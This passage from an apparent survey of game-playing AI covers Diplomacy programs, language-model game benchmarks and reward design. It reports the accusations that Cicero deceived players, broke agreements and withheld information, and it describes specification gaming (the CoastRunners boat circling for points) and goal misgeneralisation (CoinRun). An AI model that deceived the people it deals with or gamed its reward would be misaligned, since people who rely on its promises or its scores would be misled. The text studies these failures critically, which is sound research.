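DORA's greater strength alone doesn't seem to explain SearchBot's terrible score among six DORAs. A stronger program should have scored well above 14.3% among six SearchBots, and DORA didn't. The two training runs give even better evidence, because the programs they produced learned by the same method and differed only in their random starting points, yet each did badly among copies of the other.

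For example, Anna and Ben want to capture a region together, which works only if one attacks and the other supports. It doesn't matter who does which. In one training run they may settle on Anna attacking, and in another on Ben attacking. Both arrangements are equilibria, since neither player gains by changing roles alone. But if we pair Anna from the first run with Ben from the second, both attack and the plan fails, even though each always succeeded in training.

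The Lemonade Stand Game has the same problem, but two-player zero-sum games don't. The problem is probably limited in six-player poker because the players can hardly cooperate.

### Staying close to human play

The simplest way to learn human conventions is to train a network to predict what people do. But such networks often play worse than the people they imitate. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, combined imitation with planning in a method called piKL. It assumes that each player tries to maximise

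expected score − λ × KL(π, τ)

where π is the player's policy, τ is the policy of a network that imitates people, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Unlike DeepNash, which keeps replacing its reference strategy, piKL always uses the same imitation of human play.

If the expected scores are fixed, the best policy gives each action *a* a probability proportional to

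τ(a) × exp(Q(a) / λ)

where Q(a) is the action's expected score. Suppose people in Ben's position support 90% of the time and attack 10% of the time, but attacking has an expected score of 0.25 and supporting only 0.20. With λ = 0.1, Ben attacks about 15% of the time. With λ = 0.01, he attacks about 94% of the time. In the full method, each player's scores depend on what the others do, so piKL repeats the calculation for everyone until their policies settle.

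*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used this idea throughout self-play to train a program called Diplodocus. When Diplodocus predicts other players' moves, it uses several values of λ, from 0.0001 to 0.1, because some people stick to common moves more than others do. For its own orders, it normally uses 0.0001. It therefore predicts that others will play much like people, but can choose better moves itself.

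Two versions of Diplodocus played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had one program and six people, who knew that a program was playing but not which player it was. The two versions scored 27% and 26%, each with a standard error of 4 points. DORA scored 13%, about what an average player would get, and ranked 32nd among the 43 participants who played at least five games. Bakhtin and colleagues concede that the standard errors are too large to show that Diplodocus was better than the best people. Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which program was which, and all three chose a version of Diplodocus as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

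### How Cicero plans and talks

Later in 2022, a team at Meta presented Cicero, which plays the full game, including private conversations. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, describes how Cicero combines a language model with planning like that of Diplodocus. The language model was trained first on text from the internet, then on 12.9 million messages from 40,408 human games.

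During each negotiation period, Cicero goes through the following steps:

1. It predicts what each player will do, using the board and its own conversations with them.
2. It adjusts these predictions with piKL, which takes account of what each player would gain.
3. It chooses the orders that do best against the predicted ones, with a small penalty for orders that people would be unlikely to give in its place.
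4. To write to another player, it gives the language model its own planned orders and a set of orders that it would like that player to choose and considers likely.
5. It filters the message, and then either sends it or throws it away.

Cicero recalculates its plan every time it sends or receives a message. In one example, it plays France and offers England a truce. If England agrees, Cicero predicts an 85% chance that the English fleet will withdraw, and pulls back its own. If England refuses angrily, Cicero predicts an attack and strikes first. If England agrees but asks Cicero to leave two regions undefended, Cicero withdraws its fleet but keeps its armies where they are.

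To train the language model to talk about planned orders, the team had to label millions of old messages with the orders each one implied. The orders that players went on to give were unreliable labels, because some players had lied and others had changed their minds. The team therefore trained another network to infer the implied orders, using only turns in which players seemed to have told the truth. In a test of 126 situations, experts judged 93% of Cicero's unfiltered messages consistent with its plan, compared with 76% for a version that wasn't given the plan or the board position.

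The filters caught many of the remaining mistakes. One group of filters detected 83% of nonsensical messages in a small test. Another filter caught 65% of messages that contradicted the plan. A third removed messages that would lower Cicero's expected score, for instance by warning a player of an attack.

Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022, with five minutes for each round of negotiation. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 human opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of players with more than one game, and second among the 19 with at least five. These results support the team's description of its play as "human-level", but not as superhuman. Nobody told the players that they were facing a program. One mentioned suspecting this after a game, but the others did not follow up.

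### Was Cicero honest?

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had made Cicero "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". According to Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie*, the designers chose honesty because strong players depend on alliances for their long-term plans, so lying helps them less than it helps beginners.

Peter Park, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Courthouse News that this claim had stood out to him when he read the paper. He and his colleagues went through records of Cicero's games, and in *AI Deception* (2023) they accuse it of premeditated deception, broken agreements and outright lies. In one game Cicero, playing France, made a commitment they say it never intended to keep. In another, playing Austria, it attacked Russia after agreeing not to. It also led a human player to believe it had a girlfriend.

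Much of this behaviour is unsurprising given Cicero's design. The planner controls what Cicero says about its own orders for the current turn. For later turns, the plans come from a network that imitates people, and nothing requires Cicero to follow them. It can also change its orders after making a promise, without telling the other player. No plan controls what it says about life outside the game, so its mention of a girlfriend probably came from the human messages it learned to imitate.

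The forum post *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* therefore calls Cicero honest only in a narrow sense, since its messages are meant to convey its current plan but can leave things out. Screenshot Media's *Meta’s new AI can deceive and beat humans* quotes Noam Brown, one of Cicero's developers, as saying that "there are situations where the bot will strategically leave out information". Cicero withholds information in this way when its filter removes messages that would hurt its position.

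Whether Cicero lied also depends on what counts as lying. A commentary in Communications of the ACM points out that Cicero plays without directly representing thoughts such as "if I threaten Germany, they may agree to help". If a lie requires an intention to create a false belief, it's doubtful that Cicero told any, but a player who relied on its promise could still lose territory.

Park and his colleagues chose striking examples, which can't show how often Cicero broke its promises. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues tried to measure this in 24 new games, each with two to four people and copies of Cicero in the remaining seats. They asked the people to mark their own lies and any messages they suspected were lies. They also used software to compare players' promises with their orders.

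| | Cicero to people | People to people |
|---|---|---|
| Messages that the recipient thought were lies | 14.4% | 7.1% |
| Messages with a commitment that the software judged broken | 0.76% | 1.5% |
| Attempts at persuasion that succeeded | 10.9% | 21.1% |

People suspected Cicero of lying twice as often as they suspected each other, but by the software's count, Cicero broke commitments half as often as they did. The suspicions are poor evidence of dishonesty, because people spotted only five of the 45 lies that other people admitted telling them. The players also knew that programs were taking part, and they lied to Cicero much more than to each other, so they may have treated it as an enemy from the start.

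Only about half of the broken commitments the software reported were real, and it missed about 29% of the ones that experts found. It couldn't detect the betrayal of a general alliance because it only compared specific moves. The comparison between Cicero and people is therefore useful only if the software made similar mistakes for both.

Cicero kept its word about specific moves often enough, at least compared with people, to be called "largely honest." That doesn't mean other players could safely trust it, since a Diplomacy player can keep 50 promises and then win by breaking one.

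Cicero won 20 of these 24 games, and Wongkamjan and colleagues argue that it did so more through tactics than through communication. In 180 games between copies of Cicero, the best form of communication they tested gained a player an estimated 0.2 supply centres, which could easily be chance, while playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8. Games between copies can't show how a silent Cicero would have done against people, who might have ganged up on a player who never answered.

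### Language models without special training

Researchers have since tried general-purpose language models in Diplomacy without training them for it. In *SPIN-Bench* (2025), most models could not complete even a minimal single-player version. The exceptions were OpenAI's o1-preview, o1 and GPT-4o. Some of the others failed to attack units to take more supply centres.

Later that year, *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) introduced software that lets any language model play the full game. Each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a fairly small model. Larger models generally scored higher, and 6–14% of orders contained errors. OpenAI's o3 and Kimi-K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did best. The other players stayed friendly towards o3 even when it had a large army, but their messages to Kimi-K2 were much less friendly. Testing one model cost between $15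 and $250. Because the opponents were all weak programs, the scores don't show how the models would do against people or Cicero.

### How much human data each game needs

The best self-play programs for chess, Go, two-player poker and Stratego needed no human games, and neither did DORA in two-player Diplomacy. KataGo's weakness does not change this, because KataGo needed practice against a wider range of opponents, and most of those that exposed its weaknesses were other programs. People helped by writing ring positions and reporting new ones from online play, but these positions made up less than 1% of its training games.

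Seven-player Diplomacy is different even without messages, because a player has to know which of many workable conventions people use. How a program uses human games also matters. Bakhtin and colleagues compared programs with the same network design, each playing in a mixed group of other programs.

| Program | Use of human games | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | None | 13% |
| DNVI | As a starting point for self-play | 15% |
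| DNVI-NPU | As a starting point, and to propose orders throughout self-play | 20% |
| Diplodocus (two versions) | As a fixed reference throughout self-play | 28% and 29% |

Starting from human play helped only slightly, because self-play gradually replaced the human conventions with new ones. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) keeps its model of human play fixed throughout training to prevent this.

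The full game of Diplomacy needs the most human data, because players also have to talk. Cicero's team had 125,261 human games to learn from, about a third of which included messages between players. More computing power could not have replaced these games, because two copies of a program can negotiate in a code that nobody else understands.

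## Language models as game players

Cicero combined a language model with a planner built for Diplomacy. Researchers now also test general language models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Gemini, on games they were not built to play. AlphaZero's results show how far one training method can get in a single game after millions of practice games. A general model's results might instead reveal something about its ability to plan, deal with uncertainty or work out new rules, or they might only show that its training text covered the game thoroughly.

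A language model produces text, so it needs another program, called a *harness*, to connect it to the game. The harness describes the position, prompts the model for a move and checks that the move is legal. It also determines how much of the earlier game the model receives and what happens after an illegal move. These choices can affect the results as much as the choice of model.

### Kaggle Game Arena

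In August 2025 Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a Google-owned site for data science competitions, launched a public series of matches between language models. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* argues for using games because models may have memorised the answers to ordinary tests, and because a game gets harder as the opponents improve.

The series opened with a chess knockout between eight models. OpenAI's o3 won, and Chessdom's *o3 OpenAI wins Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Chess* reports that it beat Kimi K2, o4-mini and xAI's Grok 4–0 each. If the players were equally strong, o3 would win all twelve games about once in 4,000 attempts, so luck is unlikely to explain the result. But a knockout gives little information about how the other seven models rank, since the second-best could meet the best in the first round.

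For the permanent ranking, every model therefore plays every other model more than a hundred times. Even 100 games leave some doubt, because if two equal models play without draws, one of them could easily win 60, which would look like a lead of about 70 Elo points. At 100 games per pair, eight models need 2,800 games and 20 models need 19,000.

Lanctot (2026), in *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, tries to reduce this cost with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each player a strength *s* and assumes that

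chance that A beats B = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

If player A has a strength of 3 and player B has a strength of 1, A should win 75% of their matches. A scheduling program estimates how uncertain each comparison is and assigns more matches to the close ones. In a test with ten games, including board games, games with hidden information and games of conversation, it reduced the number of matches by about 62%. The combined ranking gives each game equal weight, so a game that produces results quickly does not dominate.

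Game Arena added two-player no-limit hold'em and Werewolf in February 2026. In Werewolf, players talk and vote to identify the werewolves among them, who try to avoid discovery. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the rankings in both chess and Werewolf. Google helps run the competition, so it matters that the harnesses and game software are public and others can check them.

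Kelly, a product manager at Google DeepMind, writes that the models choose chess moves by pattern recognition, much as people do, and that their written reasoning mentions pawn structure and king safety. Those mentions are weak evidence of how the models choose moves, because the terms appear throughout the chess books and websites the models learned from. The models' Elo ratings come from games against one another, so they aren't directly comparable with those of people or Stockfish. When the series began, Google said that Stockfish and AlphaZero would "without a doubt" beat every leading language model.

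### How many hands a poker ranking needs

In 2025 the website PokerBattle.ai had nine language models play no-limit hold'em for five days. According to tbreak's *OpenAI o3 wins AI poker tournament*, each started with $100,000 in play money, and the big blind was $20. SweetSoftPillow's *AI Poker Tournament Results* lists the profits of the top three after 3,799 hands each. The last column converts them to the unit poker researchers use.

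| Model | Profit | Thousandths of a big blind per hand |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | $36,691 | 483 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $33,641 | 443 |
| Grok | $28,796 | 379 |

These figures are many times a good professional's win rate. But Meta's Llama 4 lost its entire $100,000, almost exactly what the top three won combined. The order of the top three may partly reflect which of them happened to be in the hands where Llama 4 lost its chips.

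Pluribus's results give an idea of how much luck to expect. Before the adjustment for luck, its average over 10,000 hands had a standard error of 88 thousandths of a big blind, which implies that the result of a single hand typically varies by about 8.8 big blinds. The standard error of an average over *n* hands is then 8.8/√*n* big blinds, and a 95% margin of error is about twice that. Adjusting for luck with AIVAT cuts the number of hands needed for the same precision to about a ninth.

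| Margin of error, in thousandths of a big blind per hand | Hands needed | Hands needed with AIVAT |
|---|---|---|
| ± 280 | 3,800 | 420 |
| ± 100 | 30,000 | 3,300 |
| ± 50 | 119,000 | 13,000 |
| ± 10 | 3 million | 330,000 |

By this estimate, o3 was very probably a winning player at that table. Its lead of 40 over Claude Sonnet 4.5 is very weak evidence that it was the better player, because the margin of error on the difference between them is about 400. Two players that close would each have to play roughly 370,000 hands without AIVAT to show which was better. The number may be higher, because players at PokerBattle.ai started with 5,000 big blinds and could lose far more in one hand than Pluribus, which started every hand with 100.

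Vals AI's *Poker Agent* ranks 17 models after 20,000 hands at ten-seat tables, with OpenAI's GPT 5.2 first. If the models shared the seats equally, each played about 12,000 hands, which gives a margin of error of about 160. That many hands is enough to separate strong players from terrible ones, but not to rank the best.

A good place in such a ranking doesn't show that a model plays well by the standards of specialised programs. TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* says that most of the models handled poker well but struggled with bluffing, basic arithmetic and the advantage of acting last. GPT-5.3 lost to the poker service GTO Wizard's own program by about 160 (±30) thousandths of a big blind per hand after an adjustment for luck, which is clearly much better than folding every hand. Four leading professionals lost to Libratus at a similar rate, 147,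 but they faced a different program, so the figures don't show that GPT-5.3 plays as well as they did.

### Social games and broken rules

A language model can lose a game because it has a poor strategy or because it breaks the rules. *MINDGAMES* (2026) describes a competition at NeurIPS, a large AI research conference, in which 76 teams entered 944 programs based on language models. The organisers chose four games to measure how well the programs judge what others know and intend, and recorded how many final-stage matches contained at least one error.

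| Game | What players do | Matches with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Colonel Blotto | Two players secretly divide their troops among three battlefields | 8.5% |
| Three-player prisoner's dilemma | Players talk, then privately choose whether to cooperate with each of the others | 0% |
| Codenames | One player gives one-word clues so that a teammate can find their team's words | 38.6% |
| Secret Mafia | Six players talk and vote in a game much like Werewolf | 50.3% |

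In Codenames, every recorded error was an illegal clue, usually one that gave away a hidden word, and each error ended the game. A team could therefore win many matches just by giving legal clues. In Secret Mafia, some programs tried to protect eliminated players, and a few made an unusually large share of the mistakes. The organisers concluded that a program's ranking could reflect how well it survived its opponents' errors as much as how well it played. The perfect record in the prisoner's dilemma is also misleading, because the software replaced invalid choices with a default move.

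In the game Mafia, language models won more easily as members of the mafia, who have secret knowledge, than as villagers, who must work out who is lying. One team raised its program's win rate as a villager from 16% to 60%, but the same program already won about nine games in ten as a member of the mafia. Several teams also found that their models were reluctant to lie outright when playing the mafia.

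Training helped more than size in the group of three games that excluded Secret Mafia. A model with 8 billion parameters, trained on the games by reinforcement learning, finished ahead of GPT-5, which had only received instructions. Adding software without training could make a model play worse. In Secret Mafia, one team gave its model a system for storing memories and making deductions, and the model's win rate fell from 25% to 16.7%. After training on examples from a stronger model, the same design won 45% of its games.

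Another team's network for Colonel Blotto won 78.4% of its games with only 6.8 million parameters. It learned from examples that language models produced, but it chose its moves without one. If such a small network can do well, a high score in Colonel Blotto is poor evidence that a program understands other minds.

### Games a model has not seen before

Another drawback of chess and poker as tests of general ability is that people have written about them for centuries, and much of that writing is on the internet, where developers collect training text. To get around this, Alrashed, Wang and Orabona (2026) invented a trading-card game in *Cards Against Contamination*. They published its rules but kept the cards used for testing secret.

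They also measured how much a little practice could inflate a score. They took a small language model that won 16% of its games against a simple opponent and trained it on 10,000 examples, including 2,000 from games of this kind played by a stronger program. Its win rate rose to 30%. The team calls this contamination, but learning from good examples is also an ordinary way to get better at a game. The experiment shows that we can't learn much from a score about how a model handles something new unless we know what it practised on.

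Without such practice, the 17 language models tested did badly. Their opponent simulated random games after each legal move and chose the move that won most often. The models won an average of 35.8% of the time when it simulated one game per move, and 2.5% when it simulated 1,000. Newer models might do better, and some of the losses came from answers in the wrong format, which the software replaced with random moves.

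Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, and his colleagues argued in 2026 that this weakness is general. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* quotes them as saying that when a language model plays a game it has not seen before, "the result is almost certain failure". NYU's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game* gives their reasons. Programs trained by reinforcement learning can fail when the colours on the screen change. Search needs a fast, accurate simulator, which most modern video games can't provide. Language models learn mainly from text rather than sequences of game positions and moves, and when they do succeed at a video game, they often rely on elaborate software built for that game.

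Togelius had also updated an older set of test games for language models. In NYU's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?*, he says of the models, "They fail. They absolutely suck. All of them." *GVGAI-LLM* (2025), which presents more than a hundred simple games to language models as text, found that the models followed rules inconsistently.

Togelius and his colleagues propose a better test, in which one system must learn to win any of the 100 most popular games on Steam or Apple's App Store, with no earlier training on them and in about the same playing time as a person. They point out that a reinforcement-learning program driven by curiosity might need 37 hours of continuous play to finish a game, while people usually master even completely new mechanics in under ten hours.

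### ARC-AGI-3

The best evidence on the claim about unseen games comes from *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), a set of 135 small puzzle games. The non-profit foundation designed them to differ from existing games and from one another. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell, but gets no explanation of what the keys do or how to win. Each game has several levels that add new complications. Most people who solve a game do so within minutes.

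For each level that a model completes, it scores

(actions a person needed / actions the model needed)²

up to a limit slightly above 100%, and later levels count for more. The person in this formula is a fairly efficient one among the ten who tried the game for the first time. If the person needed ten actions and the model needed 20, the model scores 25% for the level. If it needed 100, it would score 1%, though in practice the foundation stops a model after five times the human number. A model that finished every level at that limit would therefore score 4%.

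When the test came out in March 2026, no model did even that well. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gave the highest score as 0.37%, for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. After a revision in April, the highest was 0.50%, for Anthropic's Opus 4.6. The foundation contrasted this with a human score of 100%, which means only that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it. OpenAI later estimated that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

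Togelius and his colleagues seemed to be right, and the next models did little to change that. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Scores then rose quickly. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% and Anthropic's Opus 5 had reached 30.2%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own memory features. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels in a run with the second harness.

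Language models no longer fail at every game they haven't seen, but it is less certain how far the improvement extends. Opus 5 was the first Anthropic model to come out after the puzzle format was published, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests that Anthropic may have trained it on similar puzzles. Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor on Witness, a private set of puzzle games. It worked out the hidden rules of one conventional puzzle before making a move, but did worse than the older model on a game that combined rules in an unusual way. Greg Kamradt, one of the people behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that one bad result might be an isolated lapse and that Opus 5 had improved on Witness overall.

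The puzzles are also much simpler than the games in Togelius's proposed test. They wait for the player to move, always respond to the same action in the same way, and take a person about 20 minutes at most. ARC Prize says that Astra's result is not proof of general intelligence. OpenAI offers some evidence from a commercial game, citing a run in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ended. But the game is a sequel, so the model could have learned a lot from writing about the first one. A single success is also far short of 100 games within a human time limit.

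### What the harness changes

Astra's two scores differ by 37 points because one harness preserved much more of Astra's earlier reasoning. Newer language models write out private reasoning before they answer. With the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it had chosen to write. The other harness also kept Astra's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarised the record when it grew too long.

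OpenAI had found a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness used at the time deleted the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used summaries, the model scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and wrote a sixth as much text.

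The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%. The comparison isn't fair, because OpenAI used the public games, while Opus 5's score comes from a hidden set that the ARC Prize Foundation deliberately made harder. With the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the hidden ones.

A harness can also contain knowledge of the games. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses after studying three of the public games, then tried the harnesses on others. With a harness, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on one game but stayed at 0% on another. The first result shows that the model could read the grid and send valid moves but lacked a strategy. It is little evidence of whether the model could have found that strategy itself. For the same reason, the foundation does not accept scores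 on the 25 public games as evidence of general ability. Researchers still use these games, and *VISTA* (2026) uses them to test a harness that presents the games as images.

François Chollet, who designed the ARC tests, distinguishes harnesses made for the test from general settings that any customer can use, and accepts the latter as long as people report the settings and the cost. This seems reasonable, since a person who plays these games remembers why they made their last move. A common harness is still useful for comparing companies' models. The gap between Astra's scores partly measures how well it writes notes to use later.

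ARC Prize tested Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, which control how much it thinks before acting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The harness made more difference than the effort setting. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. Human testers cost about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

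### Games as training for reasoning

Some researchers use games to train language models as well as test them, hoping the skills will transfer to other tasks. Such transfer would be valuable because a game can supply endless practice with a clear result, while people need time to write good mathematics problems with checked answers.

*SPIRAL* (2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, by self-play on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn's three-card poker and a simple negotiation game. The model wrote out its reasoning before each move, and its reward depended only on the result of the game. Kuhn's poker slightly favours the second player, so breaking even is a better result in the first seat than in the second. The training method therefore kept a separate average result for each seat and rewarded the model for beating it.

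Training a language model on three-card poker alone improved its results by 8.6% on mathematics tests and 8.4% on general reasoning tests, though it practised no mathematics. As a control, the researchers trained a copy of the model to imitate 25,000 games by an expert player, and it improved less. They attribute the transfer to habits that are useful in both poker and the tests, such as working through cases one at a time and calculating expected values. For example, a player who holds the middle card and faces a bet has to consider each card the opponent might hold and calculate the expected value of calling.

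This result is harder to interpret because the starting model was a base model, which has learned to continue text but has had little training in answering questions. Almost any training that rewards such a model for reasoning step by step and finishing with a clear answer might raise its test scores. The same method produced an average gain of only 2% in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which already reasoned well. Much of the larger gain may therefore have come from bringing out abilities the base model already had, although stronger models also have less room to improve.

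*Play to Generalize* (2025) used visual games, including Snake, to train a model that accepts both images and text. The model then did better on mathematics problems with pictures and on questions from a range of academic subjects. But when the researchers varied the instructions and the rewards, they found both critical to the result. Some of the improvement may therefore come from how the researchers told the model to think about the game.

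Transfer from one game to another is a more modest goal. *Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (2025) trained an agent on Minesweeper and then had it play Frozen Lake, in which the player crosses a grid without falling into a hole. The agent improved at Frozen Lake as it played, even though its network no longer changed. An agent trained on Frozen Lake likewise improved at Minesweeper. Both games involve avoiding dangerous squares on a small grid, so we can't infer from these results whether training on either would help with algebra, let alone with moral conduct, which a later section considers.

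### Thinking longer

Noam Brown, who helped build Libratus, Pluribus and Cicero, later joined OpenAI and worked on o1, the company's first model trained to reason at length before answering. In a 2024 TED talk he said that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds about a hand had helped as much as making it 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. He believes language models also benefit from more time to think.

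Pluribus and AlphaGo Zero both relied heavily on computation during play, and language models show a similar benefit in unfamiliar games. In one study, researchers had a language model invent two-player games, then trained opponents for them by self-play. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet won 7.5–9% of their games against these opponents, while the reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which use more computation before answering, won 31–36%. The models also differed in their training, so the extra computation may not explain the whole gap.

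Chess programmers had learned the value of search decades before poker programmers did. Poker showed that search could also work when players can't see each other's cards. *ARC-AGI-3* instead traces o1 to the 2022 discovery that older language models gave better answers when a prompt led them to write out intermediate steps.

A poker program thinks by using the exact rules to compare the possible actions and calculate what each is worth against a range of hands. A language model thinks by writing text, which may contain a false assumption or an illegal move, and usually no simulator corrects it along the way. More thinking doesn't reliably help either kind of program. Unrestrained search made Ataraxos play worse, and with the standard harness Astra scored half as much at low reasoning effort as it did with none.

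## Game scores and intended goals

Checkmate wins a chess game, so a reward of +1 for checkmate gives a program exactly the goal its designers intend. If they rewarded captured pieces instead, the program would learn to delay checkmate while there were still pieces to take, and its score would rise as its play got worse. Researchers call this *specification gaming*, which means getting a high score in a way that the designer did not intend. Outside chess, people often have to reward a substitute, like captured pieces, because they can count clicks or exam marks more easily than they can measure what they care about.

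### The boat that never finished

The best-known example comes from CoastRunners, a video game about a boat race. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe it in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Most people think the aim is to finish quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect how well a player raced. Their reinforcement-learning program instead found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet on average the program scored 20% more than human players.

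A toy version shows why. Reinforcement-learning programs usually count a later reward for less than an immediate one, multiplying it by a *discount factor* for each step of delay. Say finishing pays 100 once and ends the game, circling pays 5 at every step, and the discount factor is 0.99. Circling forever is then worth

5 + 5 × 0.99 + 5 × 0.99² + … = 5 / (1 − 0.99) = 500

Finishing is worth at most 100, and only about 61 if the line is 50 steps away. Circling takes 23 steps to earn more than an immediate finish would. A more short-sighted program, with a discount factor of 0.9, would value circling at only 50 and would finish if the line were at most six steps away, so looking further ahead makes the problem worse here. A bigger prize for finishing would help, but with the original discount factor it would have to be more than about 826 to make finishing worth more than circling from 50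 steps away.

The program in this example has learned correctly, since 500 is more than 100, but the reward is wrong. DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a *shaping* reward, a bonus for intermediate steps that makes a task easier to learn, and notes that such bonuses can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based". To design a potential-based bonus, a designer gives each position a number, such as minus the distance left to the finish line. The bonus for each step is then 0.99 times the new position's number, minus the old position's number. Over a whole game these bonuses add up to the same discounted total whether the boat finishes or circles forever, so only the reward for finishing can affect which policy is best. This works for a race because the distance to the finish line is easy to measure.

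Clark and Amodei suggested other remedies: letting the program imitate people, having people rate its play, or training it on many racing games so that it could infer their usual goal. They warned that a program trained in this last way might learn that leaving the road brings only a small penalty and assume the same where the stakes are much higher.

*Defining and characterizing reward gaming* (2022) shows how hard it is to find a stand-in that can't be gamed. If a program can use any policy, including those that choose at random, some change of policy will raise the stand-in and lower the intended reward, unless the two rewards rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. The proof does not mean that training will find such a change. A useful stand-in may be safe if the program can choose from only a limited set of policies.

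### The coin at the end of the level

A program can also fail when its reward is correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles. The only reward is 10 points for collecting the coin, which ends the level. Software generates the levels, so a program can't just memorise a route. In training, the character always started on the left and the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall.

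The trained program handled these levels well. When the team then put the coin in random places, the program still avoided the enemies but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is *goal misgeneralisation*, which means pursuing the wrong goal in new situations even though the reward was correct in training. During training, "get the coin" and "go right" had always earned the same reward, so the rewards did not favour either goal, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

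Next, the team trained programs with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly improved the results, and a larger share helped more. Shah and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), found that limited variety could be enough. When they placed the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training, the program later found coins anywhere in the level. Variety worked less well in a maze game where a mouse looks for cheese. Langosco and colleagues had trained the mouse with the cheese always in the top right corner, and it still ran there when they moved the cheese. When they let the cheese appear in a region around the corner during training, the mouse kept relying on location until that region was quite large.

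To find out what the CoinRun program had learned, the team let the character pass through the wall at the end of the level. The character kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall. Yet the program's value function gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and these estimates did not clearly change when a coin was visible. The policy and the value function had therefore learned two different wrong goals.

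In another of their games, a program earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up one key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where every key was useful. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half were useless.

Simple incompetence is a different problem from pursuing the wrong goal. KataGo, for example, still plays to win when it falls for a ring attack, but it misjudges the position. Langosco and colleagues tell the two problems apart by calculating whether a program's movements look more like a route to a particular place or an arbitrary set of moves. In a small grid, their calculation gave a 99.99% probability of goal-directed behaviour for a program that went to the goal's old location, and about 7% for one that got stuck. They concede that the calculation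 quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

The boat and the coin differ in these ways:

| | CoastRunners | CoinRun |
|---|---|---|
| What the reward paid for | Hitting targets | Collecting the coin |
| What the designers wanted | A finished race | The coin |
| Score when the program went wrong | 20% above human players | Low |
| Type of failure | Specification gaming | Goal misgeneralisation |

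The two failures also need different remedies. The boat needed a better reward, because hitting targets would have earned points in any lagoon. The CoinRun program was already rewarded only for getting the coin, so it needed more varied training levels. Anyone who tested that program on new levels would have seen its score fall, but the boat's score was high, so its failure was clear only to someone who watched it race.

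A program might also correct itself after training. *CoinRun* (2023) reports on one that kept learning in levels where the coin had moved. It went for the coin, although it received no information about rewards in those levels.

### A hidden measure of performance

Leike and colleagues wanted tests that would expose a boat like this without anyone having to watch it. Their *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) is a set of nine small tasks on grids, each with two scores. The program trains on a visible reward, R. The researchers judge it by a hidden performance function, R*, which covers both whether it did the job and whether it did it safely. In some tasks the two are the same, and the difficulty is that conditions change. In others they differ:

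| Task | What the visible reward counts | What the hidden measure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Reaching a goal | Also a penalty for pushing a box into a corner, where it stays for good |
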